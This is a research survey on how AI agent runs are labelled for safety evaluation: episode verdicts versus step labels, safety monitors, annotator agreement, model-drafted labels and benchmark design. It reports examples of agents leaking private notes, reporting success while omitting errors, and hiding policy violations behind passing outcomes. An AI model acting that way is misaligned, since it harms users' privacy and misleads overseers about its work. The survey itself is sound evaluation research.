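# Episode-level labels and expert step-level labels in AI safety evaluation datasets

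## Episodes, steps and the labels attached to them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. It carries out a task by repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. Researchers who want to know whether agents behave safely collect records of these runs and label them. A label can cover the whole run ("this run was unsafe") or a single action in it ("the fourteenth action was the unsafe one"). Labeling a whole run takes only one reading or one automatic check. Labeling single actions takes far more work, because a competent person has to judge every action in light of everything that came before it. How well whole-run labels can substitute for an expert's step-by-step labels depends on what the data is for.

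An *episode*, also called a trajectory, is one complete run, from instruction to end. It consists of *steps*, each of which is one action of the agent together with the observation that follows it. For example, the agent searches a calendar, and the calendar returns its entries. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) represents an episode as the user's instruction followed by repeated units of thought, action and feedback. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes the thought in the action and writes the history before step t as a list of pairs, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where a is an action and o an observation.

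A *prefix* is the part of an episode from its start up to a given step, and a *segment* is any stretch of consecutive steps shorter than the episode. A *monitor* is a model that reads an agent's run and flags unsafe behaviour. A monitor that works while the agent is still running can read only a prefix.

### A run of eight steps

Take an invented case. A user tells an agent: "Move Thursday's budget meeting with Anna Berg to Friday, and let her know."

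| Step | Action | Observation | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens Thursday's calendar | Meeting at 10:00 with Anna Berg | safe |
| 2 | Looks for a free hour on Friday | 14:00 suits both | safe |
| 3 | Opens the user's private notes to find the agenda | Notes include remarks on colleagues' salaries | safe |
| 4 | Searches the contacts for "Anna" | Two entries: Anna Berg, and Anna Bergman, a supplier | safe |
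| 5 | Emails the new time to Anna Bergman, with the notes attached | Message sent | **unsafe** |
| 6 | Moves the meeting to Friday at 14:00 | Calendar updated | safe |
| 7 | Sends Anna Berg a calendar invitation | Invitation accepted | safe |
| 8 | Reports success to the user | End of run | safe |

A script that looks up the meeting in Friday's calendar returns "task done". This is an *outcome label*, an episode label based only on the result. A person who reads the whole run and sees the salary remarks go to a supplier writes "unsafe", which is a *verdict label*. The last column of the table holds the *step labels*, seven safe and one unsafe. All of these labels are correct, even though they differ.

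The outcome label depends on which part of the result the script checks. A script that compared the outgoing mail with the list of attendees would have returned "harm occurred" for the same run. Prefixes and segments can also carry labels. In this run, the first unsafe prefix is the one that ends at step 5, and every longer prefix is also unsafe. The segment from step 4 to step 6 is unsafe, but the segment from step 6 to step 8 is not.

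Some step labels are open to dispute. A strict annotator might object to step 3, since nobody asked the agent to open private notes, or to step 8, since the report leaves out the stray email. The table counts a step as unsafe only if the action itself does damage or risks it. Other conventions produce different labels. Yuan and colleagues count an episode as unsafe if the agent carries out a user's risky request without first asking for confirmation, and they leave out runs in which the agent merely fails at its task.

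Timing also matters. In TS-Bench, Mou and colleagues' dataset, each step label applies to an action the agent has proposed but not yet executed. At step 5, the question would be whether the email should be sent, given steps 1 to 4. Here the answer is clear before the email is sent. If the address book had listed a stranger's address under Anna Berg's name, the proposed email would have looked fine, and only later events would have revealed the mistake.

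### Who labels, and for which use

Labels come from domain experts, ordinary annotators, model judges and automatic rules. A domain expert knows the agent's field, as a security engineer knows what a firewall command does. An ordinary annotator follows written guidelines and would catch the misdirected email but might miss the problem with the firewall command. In agent-safety datasets, "expert" often refers to someone with modest qualifications. R-Judge's six annotators were a doctoral candidate, three master's students and two undergraduates, all of whom also co-wrote the paper. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) relied on five computer science graduate students from its own team, who had research experience in agent safety.

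A model judge is a language model that reads the run and labels it. An automatic rule checks something definite, such as a change in the state of the environment, the order of the tool calls or the values passed to a tool. According to *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), rules are quick and easy to inspect but miss implicit or unfamiliar harm. Model judges handle context better, but the paper notes that their criteria are inconsistent, they inherit bias and their verdicts are harder to explain. In many datasets, a model or a rule proposes a label and a person checks it.

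Which label one needs depends on the use, and a labelled dataset has four main ones.

Estimating how often a system misbehaves requires one reliable verdict per episode, but no step labels. It also requires a representative sample of episodes, which most benchmarks do not offer. ATBench holds 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs because its designers built safe and unsafe variants of the same scenarios, so its unsafe share of 49.7% reflects that design. Li and colleagues state that the benchmark tests evaluators rather than measuring how often deployed agents misbehave. By contrast, StepShield (2026), a benchmark of coding-agent runs, has a test set meant to resemble deployment, in which 8.1% of runs are rogue.

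The labels used to train a monitor need to match what the monitor does. Episode-level verdicts suit a monitor that reviews finished runs. A monitor that has to stop the email at step 5 before the agent sends it must score individual steps, so its developers need either step labels or a method for inferring step scores from verdicts.

The same logic applies to *testing a monitor*, but with less tolerance for error. Random mistakes in training labels may partly average out over thousands of runs, while a mistake in a test label directly affects the reported score.

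A verdict on a whole run helps least with *localisation*, which means finding where the run went wrong. Labelling the run above "unsafe" leaves eight steps where the error could be.

Researchers call a label *weak* when it is coarser or noisier than the quantity they want to know. Whether a label is weak depends on what it is used for. For example, the verdict "unsafe" on the calendar run is exactly right for counting unsafe episodes but weak for localisation.

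### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose a monitor reads 100 episodes, of which 20 are unsafe. It flags 24 episodes, and 15 of those 24 really are unsafe.

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 15/24, or 62.5%.
- *Recall* is the share of unsafe episodes that the monitor catches: 15/20, or 75%.
- *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.625 × 0.75 / 1.375, or about 68%.

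Accuracy would be 86% (15 correct flags and 71 correct passes). A monitor that never flagged anything would still reach 80%, which is why papers in this field usually report F1 first.

F1 can also be misleading. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the episodes are unsafe, so a monitor that flags every episode gets a precision of 52.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 69%. Yuan and colleagues compared eleven models with a coin-flip baseline, which had an F1 of 51.3%. Only GPT-4o, at 74.5%, scored higher than a monitor that flags everything would have.

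Precision also depends on the share of unsafe episodes in the sample. On ATBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (a model of March 2026) has a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%. This means it caught 433 of the 497 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 199 of the 503 safe runs, or roughly 40%. At the same rates, in 1,000 runs with the 8.1% unsafe share of *StepShield*, the model would catch 71 of 81 unsafe runs and raise about 364 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 16%. Precision in deployment would probably be higher than that, since in many of ATBench's safe runs the agent meets a trap and handles it well, and ordinary office traffic contains fewer such runs. Even so, precision on a balanced benchmark is not a reliable estimate of precision in a live system.

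The same formulas can give quite different results when applied to steps instead of episodes. A monitor that flags steps 3 and 5 of the calendar run has classified the episode correctly, but at the step level it has 100% recall and only 50% precision.

*Kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Its formula is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 episodes. Both label 15 "unsafe" and 70 "safe"; only the first labels another 5 "unsafe", and only the second labels the remaining 10 "unsafe". They agree on 85% of episodes. The first labels 20% of episodes unsafe and the second 25%, so chance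 agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57.

Rare labels lower kappa, which matters for step labels because most steps are harmless. If two annotators each mark 50 of the same 1,000 steps as unsafe, with 25 in common, they agree on 95% of the steps. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.47, which fairly reflects that half the steps each annotator marked were not marked by the other.

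### The datasets

R-Judge is a small dataset of 569 short records, averaging 2.6 turns each. Each record is labeled safe or unsafe, and each unsafe record also has a written description of where the risk came from, what the agent did and what followed. In one example, the user asks the agent to switch off devices without saying which, the agent switches off the security devices and the refrigerator, and food spoils. A reader could often trace such a description to a particular step, but the safe/unsafe label applies to the whole episode.

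Luo and colleagues assembled ASSEBench from runs of three language models on four earlier benchmarks. They began with 13,587 records and kept 2,293, of which 1,476 concern safety (the agent's own failures) and 817 security (deliberate attacks on it). Human experts gave each record a verdict and flagged the borderline cases. They then relabelled the borderline safety cases twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one, to show how much a score depends on the standard. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, used as a plain judge, was 68.0% accurate under the strict labels and 82.6% under the lenient ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 74.1%, so the choice of standard reverses the ranking of the two judges on the same runs.

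ATBench is newer and harder. GPT-5.2 scores 90.8% accuracy on R-Judge and 69.0% on ATBench. A language model generated its 1,000 runs from a plan that fixed the task, the tools and the place where the risk enters, and in some runs a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Besides the verdict, each unsafe run carries three diagnostic categories: the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. These name the kind of fault and give no step number, even though the generating plan specified where the trigger would go. (The trigger and the unsafe action need not fall on the same step, so the plan would not have supplied step labels ready-made.)

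The diagnostic labels were much less stable than the verdicts. When Li and colleagues audited the whole set by hand, they changed 5 verdicts and 165 diagnostic labels. Models also do worse on the diagnostic labels. GPT-5.4 had the highest verdict F1 of the models tested, at 76.7%, but correctly named the source of the risk in only 33.6% of unsafe runs and the failure mode in 13.5%. Part of that gap comes from the categories themselves, since human annotators matched the audited failure mode only 67.3% of the time. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to two widely known agent systems and kept the labels at episode level.

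TS-Bench labels individual steps. Each sample contains the available tools, the user's request, the prefix and one proposed tool call, and is labeled safe, controversial or unsafe. The dataset has 7,188 test samples and 2,193 training samples. Older datasets are still used alongside it. For example, *StepGuard* (2026), an August paper on guard models, tests on both R-Judge and TS-Bench. StepShield and HINTBench also provide step labels.

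Episode lengths reported in different papers may not be directly comparable. Li and colleagues put R-Judge at 5.25 turns, about double the figure in the R-Judge paper, which would make sense if they counted the agent's message and the tool's reply as separate turns. If so, ATBench's nine turns are four or five steps as defined here, and the invented calendar run is longer than the typical episode in any of the verdict-labelled sets.

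| Dataset | Label level | Length |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Episode verdict, with a written risk description | 2.6 turns on average by its creators' count; 5.25 by Li and colleagues' |
| ASSEBench | Episode verdict, with a flag for borderline cases | 4.96 turns on average (safety), 5.75 (security) |
| ATBench | Episode verdict, with three diagnostic categories | 9.01 turns on average |
| TS-Bench | Step | One proposed step and its prefix per sample |
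| StepShield | Step | 3 to 20 steps |
| HINTBench | Step | – |

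## How step labels are made, and how far annotators agree

A step label can come from a person who reads the run, from a model whose draft a person checks, or from the dataset's builder, who inserted the fault and so knows where it is. Much of the published evidence on these methods concerns agents that failed at their task, such as a coding agent whose patch breaks a test, rather than agents that did something unsafe. Finding the faulty step is much the same job in both cases, although a failed test gives the annotator a definite place to start, and a leak of private data that causes no visible error may not.

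### Tracing a failure back to its source

For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 3,000 runs of coding agents. For each failed run, the annotator starts from the output of the failing test and finds the step that produced the error. The annotator then asks which earlier decision led to that step, and repeats the question until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. The earliest faulty decision on this chain is the *error-critical step*. The annotator also gives it a type, such as an edit in the wrong place or a wrong hypothesis about the bug.

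The same backward tracing works on the invented calendar run, in which step 5 sent the salary remarks to the supplier. Step 4, the contact search, was not an error because it correctly returned both Annas. An annotator who accepts the opening of the private notes at step 3 stops at step 5, while a stricter one continues back and names step 3. Both have followed the procedure, so annotators also need a convention for what counts as an error.

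Li and colleagues wrote such conventions down. An ambiguous step counts as incorrect. A failed installation counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided it, and annotators could enter the execution environment to check. The annotators were the paper's authors. Each took a task and labelled all 15 runs of it, one for each pairing of model and agent framework, with access to the reference solution. A second annotator independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on the error-critical step. The conditions favoured agreement, because the runs were of moderate length, averaging between 20 and 44 steps depending on the framework, and the annotators belonged to the team that wrote the guidelines.

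### The first hazardous action

Someone building a monitor may want to label a different step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a monitor that checks each proposed action before the agent executes it. The paper defines the *first hazard step* as the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome or transition if executed.

In one of their examples, an agent locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Creating the link is the first hazard step because it is the only step that exposes the file. An annotator tracing backwards from the leak might well go further, to the move or to the decision to look for the file. A monitor has to stop the link from being created, but the earlier step is more useful to a developer who wants to know why the agent went wrong.

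Lin and colleagues also derive labels for the steps before the hazard, using a formula in place of further reading. If the hazard is at step h, a step t that comes at most K steps earlier receives the target

exp(−(h − t − 1) / ρ)

where ρ sets how quickly the value fades with distance. The hazard step itself receives 1, and steps further back than K receive 0. Take K = 3 and ρ = 2 (values chosen here for illustration) and apply the formula to the calendar run, where h = 5. Step 4 receives 1, step 3 receives 0.61, step 2 receives 0.37 and step 1 receives 0. One human judgement has produced graded labels for the whole stretch before the hazard at no extra cost.

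The contact search at step 4 now has the same target as the email that leaked the notes, although the search was harmless. The target is right as a forecast that a hazard is close, but wrong as a judgement on the step itself. Lin and colleagues use it as a forecast and train a separate score for immediate hazards, so their use is consistent. Reusing these targets as ordinary step labels, however, would teach a monitor that searching for a contact is dangerous. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) relies on a different kind of rule. According to Lin and colleagues, it estimates the probability of a future violation from hand-crafted safety states, so the human judgement goes into defining those states.

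### Two readers of the same long run

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of disagreement among annotators. The benchmark holds 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, service tasks and web browsing. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read the task, the complete history and the result, then named the step at fault, the role responsible (many runs involve several cooperating agents) and the evidence. The step at fault was the earliest one to introduce a decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end.

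After a practice round on 100 runs, two or three students independently annotated each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of annotations to compare.

| Pairs compared | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 apart | More than 20 apart | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice round | 296 | 24.7% | 13.2% | 15.5% | 46.6% | 17.5 |
| Main round, all pairs | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% | 5 |
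| Main round, same role blamed | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% | 0 |
| Main round, different roles blamed | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% | 42 |

Annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and accepting answers within five steps of each other raises agreement only to 50.3%. Most pairs therefore chose either the same step or steps more than five apart, which suggests that those who disagreed had picked out different errors as the cause, rather than disagreeing about where the same error began. This is also consistent with how agreement varied by agent, since pairs who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59% of the time and pairs who blamed different agents almost never did.

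Correcting these raw percentages for chance agreement would hardly change them. The median run has 145 steps, so two annotators choosing at random would seldom pick the same step, and kappa for the main round would be close to 0.40.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case that shows how reasonable annotators can disagree. A user wants a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returns accommodation prices with no indication of whether they are per night. In steps 73 to 77, the agent records five candidates and treats every price as the total for two nights. It recommends one of them at step 83, and the planner builds a budget on it at step 86. The flights cost $596 and the chosen room actually costs 2 × $317 = $634, so the trip comes to $1,230 before food. A checking agent approves the budget, and a later correction of a different sum does not fix the lodging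 error.

The reference label is step 73, where the misreading first appears. But the room that the agent finally chose first appears in the record at step 74, so an annotator who traced the cost would label that step. One who thought the damage was done when the agent recommended the room would label step 83. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the correct label is the step where the error was first introduced, but the annotator first has to notice that the prices were nightly, which the search result does not state.

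Two experts resolved the disagreements, and a final check of all 1,200 candidate runs removed 60 that remained ambiguous or poorly supported. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotator. If the pairs are typical, a second annotator would have chosen a different step in roughly 60% of those runs. The final check may have caught many such cases. Zhang and colleagues note that agreement among annotators does not measure the accuracy of the released labels.

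Labels this noisy are good enough to rank methods that are far apart, but they make absolute scores harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues scored six automated methods for finding the faulty step, then rescored them 10,000 times on the 294 runs, each time drawing one annotator's answer at random for each run. The best method came first every time, and the order of all six stayed the same in 98.4% of the rescorings. The best method matched a randomly drawn annotator in 23.5% of runs, while two annotators matched each other in about 40%, so a score of 100% against one person's labels was never attainable.

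### Length, and the question put to the annotator

Other papers report much higher agreement. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, collected 400 failed customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 86 failed coding runs averaging 120. Three annotators labelled each run, and a label stood if at least two of them agreed. On the step responsible for the failure, kappa was 0.91 for the service runs and 0.674 for the coding runs. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.)

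The coding figure overstates agreement because it leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues began with 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two annotators had chosen the same step. On those 86, the average pair of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. If, as the selection rule implies, no two annotators agreed on any of the 24 discarded runs, agreement over all 110 was 86 × 66.7% / 110, or about 52%. Dropping the disputed runs is a sensible way to build a test set, but it means that 0.674 is not directly comparable with LongRCA's 40.3%, which measures agreement before anyone resolved the disputes. On a like-for-like basis, the gap is 12 points instead of 27.

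Agreement fell from 91% on the service runs to about 52% on the coding runs. The guideline and the pool of annotators were the same, so differences between the runs must account for most of the drop. Length is probably one reason, and another may be that code is harder to judge than an airline booking. The kappa of 0.73 that Li and colleagues obtained in CodeTracer is consistent with both mattering, since their coding runs were closer in length to the service runs and agreement was between the two.

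How far annotators agree depends as much on the question they are asked as on the run they are labelling. For the same service runs, Qi and colleagues also asked their annotators which phase of the agent's work the faulty step fell in (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and what it contradicted (the task, the earlier history or itself).

| Question about the same service runs | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
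|---|---|---|
| Which step caused the failure? | 91.2% | 0.91 |
| In which phase of the work did it fall? | 84.0% | 0.73 |
| What did it contradict? | 68.9% | 0.41 |

Length is the same in every row of this table, so agreement declines because the question changes. The last question has only three possible answers, two of which cover nearly all cases, so guessing in the usual proportions would give about 50% agreement. Annotators could find the bad step and still disagree about what was wrong with it. The audit of ATBench found the same problem with its diagnostic labels.

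Marking every faulty step is harder still. In a pilot, three annotators went through 50 failed runs, 1,373 steps in total, and marked each step that contained an error, quoting the evidence. Kappa was 0.538, compared with 0.91 for the service runs. The pilot runs were slightly shorter, averaging 27 steps, but they came from other benchmarks, which may account for part of the difference. Qi and colleagues counted a step as erroneous only if all three annotators had marked it, and still found 381 errors, between seven and eight per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run left 331, of which the agents later repaired 205. Kappa fell to 0.378 when the annotators judged whether the agent had repaired each error, built on it or never used it again.

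For safety data, this suggests that annotators will agree to different degrees on "where did the run go wrong?" and "is this step unsafe?", and that a kappa for one is weak evidence about the other. Annotators who label every step must answer the second question, and the pilot suggests that their answers will be less stable, even on short runs.

The question "Where did it go wrong?" is also ambiguous. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three moments in each failed run of a coding agent: the decisive error, the point after which the agent did not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In their illustration, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. Annotators who each had a different one of these moments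 in mind would disagree on most runs, even if each marked that moment correctly. A better guideline would remove this kind of disagreement. The gaps of more than 20 steps in LongRCA arose among annotators who had trained on a single definition, so it is less clear how to remove them.

### When a model writes the draft

Zhao and colleagues had 1,794 runs to annotate, 610 of them successful, with more than 63,000 steps in total. They judged that annotating these by hand would cost too much, so Claude Opus 4.6 (an Anthropic model released in February 2026) wrote a structured draft with supporting evidence for each run. Two people then read the complete run, checked the evidence and set every label themselves. Their kappa on the failed runs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, and they settled their differences by discussion.

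Those are strong figures for runs that average about 42 steps when they fail, but they may be inflated by *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. If both annotators start from the same draft, they can make the same mistake for the same reason, which raises kappa. Suppose that two people working unaided would agree with each other on half of all runs, and that each would match the draft on half. If each instead accepts the draft in half of the runs, at random, both accept it in 25% of runs and always agree there. In the other 75%, at least one of them works unaided, and they agree half the time. Overall agreement rises from 50% to 62.5%, although neither has read more carefully. This doesn't show that Zhao and colleagues' annotators behaved this way, but their kappa cannot rule it out.

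Qi and colleagues looked for anchoring directly. Their annotators saw three drafts per run, from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had all been given details of the failure, such as which tests had failed. Qi and colleagues then counted how often each model's draft matched the final human label. In their main experiment, they tested the same models without the failure details.

| Model | Service runs: draft matched final label | Service runs: tested without failure details | Coding runs: draft matched final label | Coding runs: tested without failure details |
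|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 10.5% |

Qi and colleagues conclude from the draft columns that no single model consistently determined the labels. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison is a weak test of anchoring, because an annotator who always adopted one of the three drafts could produce the same numbers. Gemini's drafts alone matched 76.8% of the final service labels, so the share that matched at least one of the three drafts is at least that high and could be much higher.

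The test columns also do not show whether the drafts influenced the final labels. GPT-5.4 matched the final label on 55.8% of coding runs as a drafter and on 10.5% when tested without the failure details. Knowing which tests failed must help a great deal, but annotators may also have been influenced by reading GPT-5.4's draft, and the table does not separate the two effects. The labels do not obviously favour the models that helped to write them, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which drafted nothing, scored 48.3% on the service runs, ahead of two of the three drafting models.

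A project could test how drafts affect annotators' labels by showing drafts to a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups. Alternatively, it could include a few deliberately wrong drafts and count how many the annotators fail to correct. A LongRCA annotation took about 35 minutes, so at that rate annotating 50 runs without a draft would take about 29 hours, which is little work compared with building a full dataset.

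For LongRCA, Zhang and colleagues had a model summarize each part of a run to help annotators navigate it. The model was told to describe what happened without judging the cause. Such a summary can still mislead annotators by omitting the passage that matters, but unlike a draft, it does not suggest a cause. Agreement was lower in LongRCA than in the projects that used drafts. Drafts may inflate agreement, but LongRCA's longer runs could also explain the difference.

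### Planting the fault

A dataset builder can avoid searching for the error by creating it. In the simplest version, they take a successful run, replace the action at a chosen step with a wrong one, and let the agent continue. The builder already knows which step is wrong, so nobody has to read the run to label it, and the only work is generating the run.

Injecting errors into runs makes very large datasets possible. Zhang and colleagues compared several collections of failed runs and report that *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 runs with injected errors, and that people reviewed 100 of those runs. Its runs average 7.5 steps. LongRCA is less than a tenth of the size, but people reviewed every run and all the errors arose naturally.

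A step label that comes from the builder's own intervention, without annotation, establishes only where the builder intervened, not whether the intervention caused the failure. The agent may notice the planted error and correct it, as agents did with 62% of the non-critical errors in the pilot by Qi and colleagues, and then fail later for another reason. When builders plant a risk in the environment instead of an error in the run, as in ATBench and HINTBench, someone still has to find the step, if any, at which the agent fell for it.

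Planted faults may also differ in kind from the faults that make agents fail in practice. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop computers. Execution errors, such as a misplaced click, were the root cause in 19.1% of these runs. Planning and perception mistakes, such as picking records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity and ordering the wrong amount, were the root cause in 57.3%, and errors in ending the run in the remaining 23.5%. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors account for 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, an older dataset with injected errors.

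Injection probably does not fully explain that difference. The phone tasks in GUI-Reflection average 3.8 steps, which leaves little room for planning mistakes. In AgentNet, where the errors come from human demonstrations and were not injected, the estimated share of execution errors is even higher, at 84.3%. Still, the comparison shows that injected errors can differ greatly from the mistakes that current agents make on long tasks.

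Natural errors also take longer to surface than planted ones. A planted misclick shows up on the next screen, but Hu and colleagues found that natural errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident. In 60% of the runs where the natural error surfaced at all, the evidence first appeared at the last step. In one run, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and built on that mistake, but the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported a success that never happened. A monitor trained on planted misclicks might become good at spotting immediate contradictions but miss errors that take many steps to surface.

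Hu and colleagues' own method has much of the benefit of planting errors, but uses errors that agents make themselves. They built each task as an executable graph, so they knew the correct value at every stage, and then had agents attempt the tasks. Comparing a failed run with the correct values shows where it went wrong, and human annotators verified the result for the test set. In the calendar example, the correct recipient would be Anna Berg's address, so the comparison would flag step 5.

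The method needs tasks whose intermediate results have a computable right answer, which rules out much safety work. For example, comparing two values can't show whether the agent should have opened the private notes at step 3. The resulting runs are also tidier than natural ones, because experts fixed any unrelated mistakes before the root cause, leaving exactly one error in each prefix.

### What the same money buys

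Zhang and colleagues report that a typical LongRCA annotation took 30 to 40 minutes. Their annotators were members of the research group, so they give no market price for this work, and a budget has to rest partly on assumptions. If an annotator costs $40 an hour, a project with $10,000 can pay for 250 hours, or 15,000 minutes. This example also assumes that the runs resemble LongRCA's, which have a median of 145 steps.

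| What the annotator delivers | Minutes per run | Basis | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict after a quick reading | 10 | assumed | 1,500 |
| Verdict after a full reading | 25 | assumed | 600 |
| The one step at fault, single reader | 35 | midpoint of the reported time | about 430 |
| The one step at fault, two readers and adjudication | 94 | reported time, plus assumed adjudication | about 160 |
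| A label on every step | 145 | assumed, one minute per step | about 100 |

The fourth row accounts for the disagreement between annotators in LongRCA. Two readers need 70 minutes per run, and they will choose different steps in about 60% of runs. If two experts then spend 20 minutes each on each of those runs, the average rises by 24 minutes.

On these assumptions, one faulty-step label from a single reader costs as much as three and a half quick verdicts, and one adjudicated label costs as much as nine. These ratios don't depend on the hourly rate if the same people do both jobs. If ordinary annotators paid half as much per hour can give the verdicts, the ratios double.

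Episode labels take little work mainly when nobody has to read the whole episode, so the ratios depend heavily on the assumed ten-minute reading. When the harm is obvious, or a script has already checked the result, ten minutes may even be more than an annotator needs, and an automatic outcome label takes almost no work once someone has written the check. When the harm is one misdirected attachment in a run of 145 steps, the annotator must read nearly everything to reach a sound verdict, and has often found the faulty step by then. The second row then applies, and identifying the step takes only 1.4 times as much work as the verdict.

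The 100 runs in the last row, at 145 steps each, contain about 15,000 step labels, which may be a large training set for a monitor that scores single actions. For estimating how often agents misbehave, the sample is still only 100 runs, because all the steps in a run come from one agent working on one task.

A project can combine rows. If it only needs to know where unsafe runs went wrong, it can collect quick verdicts on every run and locate the faulty step only in the runs judged unsafe. For 1,000 runs with StepShield's unsafe share of 8.1%, the quick verdicts take 10,000 minutes. Locating the fault in the 81 unsafe runs, with one reader each, adds 2,835 minutes, or 28%. If half of the runs were unsafe, it would add 17,500 minutes, or 175%. Locating faults therefore adds the least work in data that resembles deployment, where unsafe runs are rare. However, this approach won't locate the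 fault in an unsafe run that the quick verdict misses.

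## When an episode label is true of its steps

A quick verdict on a run is much cheaper than a label on every step, so many projects collect verdicts and try to infer the unsafe steps from them. That inference needs a rule connecting episodes to steps. The usual one is the *any-step rule*, under which an episode is unsafe exactly when at least one of its steps is. If yₜ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, the label of an episode with T steps is

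Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_T)

When labels are only zero or one, taking the maximum is the same as a logical "or". Machine-learning researchers call this the standard multiple-instance assumption. *Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) states that a "bag" is negative if and only if all its "instances" are negative. *HINTBench* (2026) builds part of the rule into its data format, in which a safe run always has an empty set of risky steps and an unsafe run may have one or several.

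If the rule holds, every step in a run judged "safe" is safe, and a run judged "unsafe" has at least one unsafe step, though the verdict doesn't show which. In the invented calendar run, the reader's verdict of "unsafe" is consistent with the rule, but the script's "task done" breaks it if someone takes it to mean "safe".

### Unsafe steps without harm

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that approves or blocks the tool calls of customer-service agents. In one airline task, the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a fare difference of $192. The verifier accepted the claim without checking it. The booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The database therefore did not change, which was the correct result, and the task counted as a success in all four trials, although that label is wrong for the step in which the verifier accepted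 the claim.

Such steps are common in successful runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts *near misses* in runs that passed on outcome. A near miss is a call that changes the database without a check that the policy requires first. For a standard agent, near misses made up 25.4% of the state-changing calls in passing airline runs and 47.6% in passing retail runs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, concealed a violation. These "corrupt successes", as they call them, resemble correct answers reached by wrong reasoning.

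Many of these violations are minor, however. Among 140 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found 128 in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, for a total of 449 cases. This breaks the protocol but endangers nobody, so the 27–78% range is a poor estimate of how many successful runs contain a dangerous step.

A person who reads the whole run can catch the gift-card payment, provided the guidelines count attempts, as those in *StepSafe* (2026) do. Readers can also wrongly penalise steps that only look bad. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted agents from successive points in a run and measured how often they still succeeded. In runs where the chance of success fell late, 46 of 109 fault labels from model judges were placed before the fall, on a step that looked like a mistake but did not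 lower that chance.

### Bad outcomes without an unsafe step

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly tested three agents on twelve routine tasks that involved sensitive data but no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes a flight-booking run in which the browser tool did not show the agent the destination and date fields. The agent told the user that it could not safely complete the booking and should not invent one. This run would fail a check for a confirmed reservation, although the agent was right to stop.

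The fault can also lie in the rules or in the checker. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes a failure to the policy if the agent relied on a particular clause that is ambiguous or does not cover the case, and a competent human could defensibly have made the same decision. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) finds that some checkers for simulated robot tasks can withhold credit when the robot completes the task by a route the checker's programmer did not foresee, or give credit when the robot merely passes through the accepted state.

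Verdict labels have a similar error when the labeller judges the situation instead of the agent's conduct. A run that contains a malicious request looks dangerous even if the agent refuses. *StepGuard* therefore predicts the source of the risk separately from whether the agent behaved safely. The annotation instructions in *StepSafe* go further and require annotators to decide afresh whether any of the agent's actions supports a released "unsafe" label.

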